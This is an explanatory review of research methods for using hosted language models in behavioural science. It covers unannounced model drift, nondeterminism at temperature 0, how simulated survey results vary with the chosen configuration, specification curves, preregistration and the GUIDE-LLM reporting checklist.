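The researcher's own software can also introduce changes. Haonan Huang found in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that Anthropic's command-line program, by default, sent each question with descriptions of 30 tools and a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering. Huang could reduce this material but not eliminate it. An update to such a program can change the prompt even when the researcher's question, the model and the settings stay the same.

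### Different answers at temperature 0

Rounding can make a hosted model's answers vary even with a fixed version and a temperature of 0, because busy servers may add the same numbers in a different order. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Answers can also vary because some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and other users' requests can affect which ones.

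*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often models change their verdicts when they repeatedly judge which of two answers is better. Four models from Google and Anthropic judged the same material ten times at a temperature of 0 on Google's cloud service, which reported the same version of each model throughout. The share of verdicts that flipped between runs ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most stable, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5% to 10% of its verdicts on the main benchmark.

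The flips were concentrated in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on that benchmark, but about 40% on the items where its verdict varied at all. The flips also mostly cancelled out. When Gemini ranked ten models, it placed the same models at the top in all ten runs, although the noisier Sonnet judges reshuffled their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. So an average over hundreds of questions may be repeatable even if the answer to one closely balanced moral dilemma changes from run to run.

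Ayyagari did not test which of the suspected numerical causes was responsible, and results from one cloud service may not apply to others.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, counted distinct texts rather than distinct verdicts. At a temperature of 0, the number of distinct outputs was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a locally run Llama model, which would be about seven and three texts in 30 runs. These figures are weaker evidence than Ayyagari's because different wording does not necessarily mean a different answer, and because the paper gives the wrong release date for the Llama model.

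### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with August results for the same two model names. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed for ChatGPT-5 and stayed roughly the same for ChatGPT-4o. The change in ChatGPT-5 was presumably for the better, because in October ChatGPT-5 through the API behaved best of the four combinations of model and access route.

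An update is the most likely explanation. The researchers used gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that is supposed to follow the version on the website, so the model behind it can change. If there was an update, it changed the model's behaviour enough to overturn the conclusion of a safety test.

The August figures come from SpiralBench, the earlier benchmark on which the study was based, not from a run made for the comparison. SpiralBench uses 30 opening prompts and has a model grade the replies, whereas the new study used 14 openings and added human graders. The simulated user was also a hosted model that could have changed. But to explain the results, any of these differences would have had to affect the conversations with ChatGPT-5 while barely affecting those with ChatGPT-4o. The stable result for ChatGPT-4o is therefore a useful control, though repeating the August test on both models in October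 would have been a better one.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6 over seven weeks

Huang found changes in Claude Sonnet 4.6 that an alias cannot explain. In documentation that Huang quotes, Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID", but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and cause minor differences.

Huang sent matched prompts through the same software in June and August 2026, about seven weeks apart. The comparison covered 768 trials.

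| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any reasoning, low effort requested | 59% | 0% |
| Length of the reasoning, low effort requested | 279 characters | 0 |
| Effect of the printed order, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Effect of replacing "approve" with "oppose", reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |

Sonnet 4.6 also began to refuse the two dilemmas about a vet.

The loss of reasoning is too large to be noise. If the model still reasoned in 59% of runs, the chance of even ten independent runs all lacking reasoning would be about 1 in 7,500. Researchers could not restore the June conditions by raising the effort setting. At maximum effort in August, the model produced about 80% as much reasoning as in June, but it now reasoned on every run.

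The halved order effect is less certain because it is based on 11 matched groups of prompts. Two larger comparisons showed reductions of 41% to 48%, which is stronger evidence that the effect shrank than that it shrank by exactly half. The identical figures for the other effect are partly due to chance, because two samples from an unchanged model at a temperature of 1 would seldom agree to three decimal places.

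Both effects were measured with reasoning off, so the change in reasoning cannot explain why one of them changed. The software sent the same template on both dates, except for the date and version stamps, so it is also an unlikely cause. If Anthropic left the weights unchanged, as it promised, the most likely remaining cause is something in the serving layer, but Huang could not identify it and found no notice from Anthropic about the changes.

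In this example, drift also looked like an effect of the software. Huang compared data collected through the command-line program with data collected later through the API, and the order effect differed by 0.057. The June and August runs, both through the program, showed that time accounted for a change of 0.091. The remaining difference, from everything else, was 0.034 in the opposite direction, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

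### A silent update inferred from eight zeros

Researchers sometimes conclude that a provider has changed a model because they cannot otherwise explain a new result. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as a judge. A program tried 11 ways of prompting another model for an answer, GPT-4o compared the results, and the program gradually favoured the ways that won. Liu scored how much preferences learned on one type of task affected those learned on another. A score of 0 means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

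| Date in 2026 | Repetitions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| May | 8 | 1.18 |
| June | 8 | 0.00 |
| 27 June | 5 | 1.25 |

Liu attributes the June result to a silent update by OpenAI and reports that the difference from May is highly significant (p < .0001). The test shows that the batches differ, but not why. Liu accessed GPT-4o through an intermediary, api2d, in May and June, then used a different service for the run on 27 June. The effect returned in that run, which used the same snapshot.

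A lasting update to that snapshot does not fit this pattern. The intermediary might have sent requests to another model for a while, or returned errors that the program treated as verdicts. An exact zero in all eight repetitions is more typical of a program that has stopped recording verdicts than of a change in GPT-4o's judgements. The procedure picks prompts at random and adjusts its preferences after each comparison, so runs would normally still differ slightly even if the judgements had changed.

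Liu could have checked several of these possibilities in June by sending a few of the same comparisons through both services on one day and reading GPT-4o's raw replies. If only one service gave zeros, the snapshot would not have been the cause.

### Running the old and new set-ups on the same day

Any difference between a published result and a later one can have three parts:

observed change = effect of a new set-up + change in the service + noise

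A study's set-up includes the prompt, settings, software and scoring rules. Researchers who rebuild an old study often change some of these without noticing. They can measure how much those changes affect the results by running the old and rebuilt set-ups on the same day under the same model name.

Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a form of chess in which a player can secretly transfer the king's status to another piece. On every turn, the model estimated which opposing piece held that status. Joshi scored its squared error relative to that of a player who gives every piece the same probability, so a score above zero means the model's estimates were worse than that player's.

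| Comparison | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, new games | 0.0530 | 0.0329 to 0.0714 |
| Rebuilt set-up minus original, same day | −0.0429 | −0.0667 to −0.0182 |
| Additional change over time | −0.0166 | −0.0483 to 0.0157 |

The model again performed poorly under the original set-up, as Joshi had reported in an earlier study, but looked much better under the rebuilt one on the same day. A researcher who had only the old published result and a new run under the rebuilt set-up could easily have reported that Google had improved the model.

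Joshi changed six things in the set-up at once, so the same-day comparison does not show which of them mattered. The study also did not establish that the service had stayed the same, because the interval for the change over time includes both zero and an effect as large as that of the new set-up.

This control is possible only if the old set-up still runs. Archiving only the prompts may not be enough, since the software around them can add its own text or settings.

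### Measuring the noise first

To recognise drift, a researcher also needs to know how much an unchanged model's results vary. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) takes two independent samples from the same model and calculates the difference between them, which should be close to zero. Kaplan calls this a null test. If two samples taken on the same afternoon differ by five points, a five-point difference between June and August is weak evidence of change.

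A model's answers can differ between runs even if the model has not changed. If it answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, two independent answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 15% when p is 92% and 50% when p is 50%. Chen and colleagues found that 67.6% of GPT-4's answers on the happy-number task differed between March and June. Kaplan notes that when they asked the same version again, only 2.8% and 7.0% of answers differed. These repeat rates may not come from the happy-number task, but the gap is large enough that random variation is unlikely to explain the change.

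Huang repeated identical prompts on three other models and calculated both the share of matching answers and the change in average stance, scored from −1 to +1.

| Model | Time between runs | Matching answers | Change in average stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 weeks | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 98.8% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 85.6% | +0.001 |

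One in seven of Luna's answers changed, but in both directions, and the average barely moved. A researcher who looked only at individual answers would suspect drift. Averages over many questions can also hide changes on single questions. On one of Luna's dilemmas, a measure of yes-no bias moved by 0.17 between two collections of identical prompts.

The number of calls limits how small a change a study can detect. With n independent calls on each date and a "yes" rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the dates is about

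1.96 × √(0.5/n)

This is 14 percentage points for 100 calls and 4 points for 1,000. If two runs of 100 calls give identical rates, the true rate may still have moved by up to about 14 points. A finding of "no significant change" is therefore incomplete without the size of the change the study could have missed. The formula covers only random sampling. Calls made within a few minutes of each other may share a busy server or a temporary fault, so spreading each run over several hours or days is safer.

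The choice of questions to repeat also matters, because answers to closely balanced questions change most after a small shift. Kaplan's results are a reason to report several measures separately. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change after two small open models received further training, but the scores for self-interest and acceptance of human oversight did.

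Reasoning can also conceal a change in a model. Kaplan trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on medical advice, an increasing share of which was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to the test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training material was harmful. With reasoning off, the same trained models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the study does not show how often providers' updates have such effects. But if a provider changes how much a model reasons by default, that could expose differences already in the weights. Testing with reasoning both on and off would help to find them.

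The order of data collection can make drift impossible to separate from the main result. If a researcher tests one wording in the first week and another in the second, any change in the service will look like an effect of wording. Huang's data have this problem. Thirteen of the 23 configurations took seven days or more, and Huang collected one form of the question after another, which left too few comparable early and late answers to check for drift within a configuration. Mixing the wordings at random throughout the collection period avoids the problem at no extra cost.

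### What a system fingerprint can show

Having the system fingerprint, OpenAI's code for the server configuration, from both dates would have helped Himmelreich interpret the trolley answers that changed within nine days. A different code on the second date would have been direct evidence that the configuration had changed, but it would not have shown what OpenAI had changed or whether the change affected the answers.

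A researcher can test whether a configuration change affects answers by comparing answers from a period when the API returns more than one fingerprint for the same model. If answers to the same prompt differ between fingerprints on the same day, the configuration is a plausible cause. If they do not, a new fingerprint later is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

An unchanged fingerprint shows only that the parts of the system it covers have stayed the same, and a filter or router may lie outside them. It also doesn't guarantee identical answers. In Ayyagari's study, the verdicts flipped even though the service reported a constant version, a label similar to a fingerprint.

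Whether fingerprints are available depends on the provider. OpenAI's API still returned them when Himmelreich ran his study in March 2026. For Claude, Huang found no API parameter for fixing the serving layer. Huang recommends recording the date of every call and repeating some of the same prompts before combining data from different periods. Repeating prompts tests the model's behaviour directly, so it can detect a change even if the provider doesn't report one.

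## One set of participants, 252 ways to simulate them

Even if a provider changes nothing, two researchers can simulate the same people and get different results, because they may choose different models, settings, prompt formats and facts to supply about each person. A configuration is one full set of these choices. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people with 252 configurations and compared the results with the people's real answers.

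### Two scales and four choices

The 85 people came from a dataset of about 200,000 people, most of whom had completed only a few of its many questionnaires. These 85 had answered background questions and completed both scales that Cummins picked. The Belief in a Just World scale has six items about whether people generally get what they deserve. People rate each item from 1 to 6, so totals run from 6 to 36. On the Gut Feelings scale, people rate their feelings towards African Americans and European Americans from 1 to 10, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

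| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model and setting | Five models at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and four reasoning models at low and high effort |
| Facts about the person | None, age and gender only, or a fuller profile with details such as education, ethnicity, income and politics |
| Presentation | All items in one prompt, one prompt per scale, or one prompt per item |

The first row gives 5 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 28 options, which makes 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations in total. Cummins simulated each person once under each configuration.

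### Three criteria

Cummins used three criteria because researchers want different things from a simulated sample. The first was whether the simulation ranked people correctly, so that someone with a high real score also got a high simulated one. A rank correlation measures this, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

The second criterion was whether the simulated scores had the same distribution as the real ones. Cummins measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. A distance of 0.10 means an average move of a tenth of the scale's length. The third was whether the simulation reproduced the correlation between the two scales, which was 0.26 among the 85 people.

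| Criterion | Human benchmark | Simulated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, Just World | 1 for a perfect match | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Ranking, Gut Feelings | 1 for a perfect match | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distribution, Just World | 0.05 between two halves of the human sample | 0.19 on average, mostly 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Distribution, Gut Feelings | 0.03 between two halves of the human sample | 0.07 on average, mostly 0.03 to 0.12 |
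| Correlation between scales | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

No configuration ranked people well. On the Just World scale, the average distance of 0.19 equals nearly six points out of a possible 30, compared with 1.5 points between two halves of the human sample. Depending on the configuration, a researcher could have reported that belief in a just world correlates with a strong racial preference, with the opposite preference or with neither.

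The configuration closest to the human correlation used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1, with the fuller profile and one prompt per item, and gave a correlation of 0.24. When Cummins changed only the temperature, the correlation was 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

### How much of the spread is chance

These four figures are weaker evidence of a temperature effect than they appear. A correlation from 85 people has a standard error of about 0.11. If the runs are treated as independent, the drop from 0.24 to 0.00 is about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, which is weak evidence. The drop to −0.18 is about 2.7 times, which is stronger. But Cummins chose this configuration because it came closest to the human figure, and the best of many results will often look worse after any change. Running it several times at each temperature would have shown how much of the drop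 was due to chance.

Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole range. If every configuration had a true correlation of 0.21, the average that Cummins found, sampling error alone would typically spread 232 usable results from about −0.1 to 0.5. Cummins also looked separately at configurations with a temperature of 0. The 31 usable ones covered the full range, from −0.40 to 0.78, so random token choice is an unlikely cause of the spread. However, simulated people often get nearly identical scores at this temperature, and a correlation can then depend on the few who differ.

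The human correlation is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. Cummins therefore split the 85 people into random halves 1,000 times and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 when the prediction came from a simulated sample. A typical configuration predicted the correlation almost as well as another 42 real people did, but 42 people give a poor estimate of a correlation of this size.

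The configuration that most often beat the human half did so in 89% of its usable splits. It used GPT-5 nano at high effort, with one prompt per scale and no facts about the person. Cummins remarks that this defeats the purpose of simulating particular people. The result is also very probably luck. If the model is given no facts about the person and answers each scale in a separate call, nothing connects a simulated person's two scores, so the expected correlation is zero. The same is true of 56 of the 252 configurations. Including them widens the range of choices, but few researchers studying the link between two attitudes would consider them reasonable.

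### Why a good ranking can come with a bad correlation

Suppose three people score 10, 20 and 30. Simulated scores of 25, 28 and 31 put them in the right order but are too high and too close together. Simulated scores of 30, 10 and 20 have the right distribution but give every person the wrong score. The random program that Kumagae and Kaneko used as a baseline is similar to this second example.

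In Cummins's data, configurations that ranked participants more accurately on the Just World scale also tended to match its distribution better (r = .39, with the sign reversed so that higher is better on both measures). But matching the distribution well on one scale was not significantly correlated with matching it well on the other (r = .12). More accurate rankings on the Just World scale also went with larger errors in the correlation between the two scales (r = .24). In the text, Cummins reports this last pattern for both scales, but the paper's table gives r = .10 for Gut Feelings, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

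Background facts may explain the pattern. They helped models rank people, because a model that receives the same prompt for everyone can rank them only by chance. But a model that relies on someone's politics or ethnicity to predict both attitudes may produce a stronger correlation between the two scores than exists in real people. A model without these facts would tend towards a correlation of zero, only 0.26 away from the human figure. Cummins did not test this explanation.

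### The claim that models reproduce human patterns

Cummins took the idea for these criteria from *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), which most researchers cite by its 2023 journal version. The paper's central concept is "algorithmic fidelity", the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model match those in human groups. Argyle and colleagues wanted a model's responses to be indistinguishable from human texts, to reveal the simulated person's background and to follow naturally from the prompt. They also wanted "pattern correspondence", meaning that the responses reproduce the relationships between attitudes, demographics and behaviour found in humans.

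Their third study was the most demanding test of pattern correspondence. They turned the records of 4,270 respondents to the 2016 ANES election survey into mock interviews with up to twelve questions on subjects such as age, religion, party and vote. They gave GPT-3 a person's answers to all but one question and had it supply the missing answer, repeating this for each question in turn. They analysed the 1,782 people with complete data.

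They then calculated Cramér's V for each pair of variables, first in the human data and then with GPT-3's answers. This statistic measures how closely two sets of categories are related, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. GPT-3's values were 0.026 lower on average, and Argyle and colleagues called the match "a stunning correspondence". The average difference was about the same at a temperature of 1 as at their usual 0.7, but at 0.001 GPT-3 overstated the relationships and described every respondent as white.

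The average makes GPT-3 look more accurate than it was, because positive and negative errors cancel. When Cummins recalculated the results, the typical error was 0.05, ignoring direction, and the human and simulated values had a correlation of 0.72. Some of the agreement also comes from the statistic used, Cramér's V. With 1,782 people and about 70 different ages, age and an unrelated variable would have a V of about 0.20 by chance. All the values involving age, human and simulated, lie between 0.18 and 0.25, so their agreement is weak evidence that GPT-3 captured anything about age.

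The distributions were often wrong even where the relationships were similar. In the interview format, 52% of GPT-3's simulated voters chose "someone else" over Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, compared with 8% of real voters. GPT-3 also made 76% of the respondents male, when the true figure was 48%. Cummins also found, with the two attitude scales, that simulations could do well on one criterion and badly on another.

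### The same test with 66 configurations

In a second study, Cummins repeated the interview test with 500 of the ANES respondents. The configurations combined four newer models, three temperatures or two levels of reasoning effort, three prompt formats and two amounts of information. The formats were the original interview, a short narrative about the person and a bulleted list. The smaller set of information left out party, ideology, vote and patriotism.

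Thirteen of the 66 configurations produced too few usable answers, mainly because models refused to guess someone's age, gender or race. For the other 53, the correlation between human and simulated values of Cramér's V ranged from .23 to .84, with a median of .58. With those three target questions excluded, all 66 configurations were usable, and the range widened to .01 to .86.

The lowest score, .23, came from Llama 3.3 at a temperature of 0 with the original interview format and less information. The highest, .84, came from GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with a narrative and full information. The best score among configurations with at least 100 complete cases was .78, so the configuration that ranked first by score alone must have produced complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 people. Small samples do not explain the whole range, however, because scores still ran from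 .23 to .78 among configurations with at least 100 complete cases.

The original score of .72 is above the median, but Cummins did not test the original GPT-3 model, so the new results cannot show whether Argyle and colleagues were lucky in their choice of settings. Still, the variation across configurations means that a result from just one is poor evidence for silicon samples in general. The best configuration on the ANES task, GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with full information, did worse than almost three-quarters of configurations on the correlation between the two attitude scales in Cummins's other study.

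### How a specification curve works

Cummins displayed these results as specification curves, a method that *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) developed for ordinary data analysis. A specification is one complete set of analytic decisions.

Researchers list every decision and its reasonable alternatives, then combine them, leaving out invalid and redundant combinations. They run all the remaining combinations, or a random sample if there are too many. They then plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each one showing the decisions behind it, so readers can easily see if all the low estimates share one decision.

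The last step tests the curve as a whole. The estimates all come from the same data, so researchers cannot treat them as independent. In an experiment, they instead shuffle the treatment labels across participants, which removes any real effect, and run every specification again. They repeat this many times to see what curves look like when there is no effect, then compare the real curve with those.

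One of the original examples was a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. Most gave an estimate in the predicted direction, but only 37 supported the claim with a statistically significant result. Critics had published four letters, each with a different analysis in which the effect disappeared, and the curve showed that their results were typical.

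With a language model, researchers' decisions affect the results before any analysis, because the prompt and settings determine what data the model produces. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 specifications of a test for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number just seen. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show the human bias and present them as evidence that it is robust.

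### A result that mostly survived

*The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh, 2026) reports more encouraging results with the same method. The researchers ran 600 specifications with six models on three questions from the 2024 ANES, varying the temperature and features of the prompt, including the persona and question framing. The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans had a consistent direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third.

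The size of the difference was less reliable. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated gap between the parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the real one. Which simulation choice mattered most depended on the topic. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variation in answers and the model explained 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model mattered most. A researcher who tested several models but only one framing would have missed the main source of variation on gun control.

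These results are compatible with Cummins's. Party is among the strongest predictors of political opinion in the United States, and it is much easier to get the direction of an effect right than its size. The two attitude scales are only weakly related even among people, so a modest error is enough to reverse the sign of the relationship. Researchers can reasonably be more confident in the direction of a simulated effect when the human effect is large, but they often use simulations because they do not know how large it is.

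### Preregistration and full reporting

Trying another configuration takes seconds and costs little, so a researcher can run many and report the one that worked. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests are independent, 20 configurations give a 64% chance of at least one false positive. A researcher can select by result without intending to mislead anyone, for example by adjusting a prompt until the answers "make sense".

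Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro's template for model experiments requires the exact model version, settings and full prompt, rules for handling refusals, and the number of prompts and models tried in pilot runs. John Horton and colleagues argued that there is little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost strengthens the case for preregistration, because it makes it easier to try many variations without disclosing them. That is convincing, but low cost also makes it easy to run the study first and register it afterwards. Making a false statement in a public registration is risky, but outsiders may have no way to detect it.

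Preregistration also doesn't make a configuration accurate. A researcher who had registered the configuration that gave 0.78 would have reported a correlation three times as large as the one found in people. Vaccaro therefore suggests registering a set of configurations and a rule for combining them. *Specification Curve* proposes the same for ordinary analyses.

Reporting every configuration exposes disagreement, but researchers still have to decide which configurations to include. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, question whether the options in such sets are interchangeable. In Cummins's first study, supplying a full profile and supplying nothing are not interchangeable. The average simulated correlation of 0.21 was close to the human 0.26, but removing the 56 configurations with an expected correlation of zero would change it. *Validating LLMs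 in social science* (2026) similarly notes that the best-performing prompt in a comparison is only the best of a limited set that reflects the researcher's intuitions.

### Tuning on some people and testing on others

Cummins recommends choosing a configuration with one group of people and testing it on another, to guard against picking one that succeeded by luck. Cummins tried this with both datasets.

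| | Result in the first half | Result in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Two attitude scales, simulated correlation | 0.17 (human 0.17) | −0.02 (human 0.36) |
| ANES, match with human relationships | .88 | .80 |

On the attitude scales, the chosen configuration matched people almost perfectly in the first half of the data but was useless in the second. With so many configurations and about 42 people, some configuration will match closely by chance. Cummins suggests the ANES result held up because that sample was larger. But the configuration chosen there was the one with fewer than 100 complete cases, so the result is less secure than a sample of 500 implies.

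A successful test also applies only to the kind of question tested. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, by Hullman, Broska, Sun and Shaw, describes a comparison of models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who checked only the established effects would have trusted the models far too much.

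High accuracy does not solve the problem either, because a model's mistakes may be related to the variable under study. If the model slightly overestimates donations by Democrats and slightly underestimates donations by Republicans, its average error can be zero while its estimate of the difference between the parties is wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which 90% of a model's labels were correct, but the 95% confidence intervals in a later regression contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

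### Correcting a simulation with human data

Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration for studies that test a hypothesis. The researcher collects answers from a sample of people, has the model predict those same answers, and also has it predict answers for a much larger group with the same mix of characteristics. For an average, one version of the method is

corrected average = human average − λ × (model's average for the people surveyed − model's average for the larger group)

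Suppose 60% of 500 people support a policy. The model predicts 72% support among those 500 and 70% in the larger group. It overestimates support among the 500 by 12 points, but this error affects both predictions and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining two-point difference suggests that the 500 are slightly more supportive than the population. With λ = 1, the method subtracts the full two points, so the corrected figure is 58%. In practice, it sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are uninformative, λ is close to zero and the human average hardly changes.

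This greatly reduces the damage a poor configuration can do. With a large enough human sample, a bad choice makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The researcher should still fix the configuration in advance, because the corrected estimates will differ slightly by chance between configurations and someone could pick the one they prefer. The people surveyed must also represent the larger group, or the researcher must be able to weight them so that they do, and the model must not have seen their answers in training.

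So far the gains have been small. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions, which narrows the margin of error by about 6%. In two social surveys with 100 human responses each, the effective sample size rose by up to 14%. More accurate predictions would help, but people don't always answer the same question the same way twice, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. Calibration also needs enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably, and a researcher who has that many may be able to answer the original question without the model.

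## The GUIDE-LLM reporting checklist

Readers can judge a study's prompt, settings and model version only if the researchers report them. Many reports are too vague, and some name the model only as "ChatGPT", a label that has covered GPT-4, GPT-4o and several dated versions of each. In June 2026, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published the GUIDE-LLM checklist in *Nature Human Behaviour*, under the title *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Its 14 items are for behavioural and social scientists who use a language model as a research tool or as an object of study.

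### Incomplete reports and failed replications

Feuerriegel and colleagues write that researchers often leave out even the exact model version or the prompt. They base this on their experience supervising students and reviewing manuscripts, not on a count.

The closest counts come from software engineering, though they don't give the share of papers that omit the model version, prompt or settings. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. One covered 85 conference papers from 2024 that centred on language models. Eighteen of these had used OpenAI models and shared their materials, but only five sets of materials were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. The other covered 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, each of which had at least one methodological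 problem specific to language models. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these problems.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff worried that published findings about language models would not replicate. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), they tested five published claims that certain changes to a prompt affect how well a model reasons. They gave six models 750 questions from five benchmarks, with and without each change, at a temperature of 0.

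| Change to the prompt | Original claim | Result in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy improves by 35.9% on average | No average improvement |
| Telling the model it is an expert | Better answers 48.5% of the time | 1% improvement, not significant |
| Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated | Worse answers for uneducated users | No significant difference |
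| Adding an emotional phrase, such as "This is very important to my career" | 115% relative improvement | 1% improvement, not significant |
| Repeating the question | Accuracy improves by 2.5% to 2.9% | Significant improvement for two Llama 3 models only |

Better reporting would have prevented only some of these failures. The researchers who reported the 115% figure had tried 11 emotional phrases and highlighted the best one. Vaugrante and colleagues used numbers from the same paper to calculate the average over all the phrases, which was 4.42% on the same tasks and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. The paper contained the information readers needed, but its headline claim did not reflect it.

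The result for "Let's think step by step" probably has another cause. The original study used GPT-3 and other models of that generation, whereas many later models write out their reasoning unprompted, so the phrase adds little. A complete description of the 2022 experiment would not have changed that. The replication also had limited power to detect an effect in a single model. It used 150 questions from each benchmark, and a gain of 8.67 percentage points for Llama 3 70B on one benchmark was not statistically significant.

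Poor reporting did cause problems elsewhere. Vaugrante and colleagues found that some of the original studies described their set-up too vaguely to be repeated exactly, and that some papers did not explain how answers were judged correct or incorrect.

### Two rounds of voting

Feuerriegel and colleagues developed GUIDE-LLM with the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals independently over several rounds. They preregistered the plan on 19 September 2025. A core team of ten researchers drafted 29 items, drawing on earlier checklists and their own experience.

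In the first round, 68 of the 105 invited experts rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). The core team dropped the only item with a negative average, on environmental impact, and merged others until 22 remained. In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item. Twelve of them were new, recruited from countries such as Brazil, India and China because the original panel was concentrated in North America and Europe. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes (at least 54) to pass, and 14 items did.

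The procedure had weaknesses, most of which Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge. The experts were also the paper's authors, since the team offered co-authorship to everyone who took part. They included Lisa Argyle, Eric Schulz and Michelle Vaccaro, who had all published studies of the kind the checklist covers. Experts could not abstain in the second round, so they had to vote even on items outside their field. They added no items, so the final checklist contained only items the core team had thought of at the start.

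### The 14 items

| Item | What the researcher reports | Votes for inclusion (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 | What the model was used for | 78 |
| A.2 | How far people supervised its output | 59 |
| B.1 | Model name, provider, size, exact version and date of access | 80 |
| B.2 | Access through an API, a website or a local copy, and whether each question started a new conversation | 68 |
| B.3 | Settings, such as temperature, and number of runs | 75 |
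| B.4 | Further training, web search, tools and other customisation | 67 |
| B.5 | Whether the model remembered earlier sessions | 63 |
| C.1 | Exact prompts | 79 |
| C.2 | Standing instructions to the model | 70 |
| D.1 | Handling of personal data | 60 |
| E.1 | Whether and how people checked the output | 68 |
| E.2 | Cleaning and conversion of the output | 62 |
| F.1 | Whether the code is public | 68 |
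| G.1 | Funding from AI companies and similar interests | 58 |

The template, *GUIDE-LLM*, explains each item in more detail. For the model version, it gives examples with a dated identifier or a download source, and warns against labels such as "GPT-4". The date of access matters even with a dated identifier, because the serving layer can still change. The checklist does not mention the system fingerprint, which could help reveal such a change.

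The item on access also covers whether the researcher asked every question in a separate conversation, which can change the answers a lot. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They fitted curves in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to a power. For two of the models, the power was between about 0.16 and 0.20 when they rated each amount in a separate prompt, and between 0.87 and 0.98 when they rated all the amounts in one prompt. Doubling the prize raises the rating by about 15% if the power is 0.2, and by 93% if it is 0.95. A reader who knew only the model and the question's wording could not tell which pattern to expect.

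Researchers list temperature, top-p, length limits, reasoning effort, numerical precision and the number of runs under settings. Readers can see from the number of runs how much data there is, but not whether the researchers wrongly treated each run as a separate participant. The template also covers only the reasoning effort researchers request, which was a poor indicator of actual reasoning in Haonan Huang's tests.

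Memory is a separate item because some chatbots carry information from one conversation into the next. If a researcher tests several wordings from one account with memory switched on, the answers to the later wordings may depend on the earlier ones.

Researchers supply the full text of their prompts, including any worked examples. If they revised a prompt during the study, they describe the revisions and say whether they made them after seeing results. This helps readers spot a prompt that someone adjusted until it gave the desired answer, but it relies on the researchers' honesty and memory. Preregistration gives stronger protection against such adjustments.

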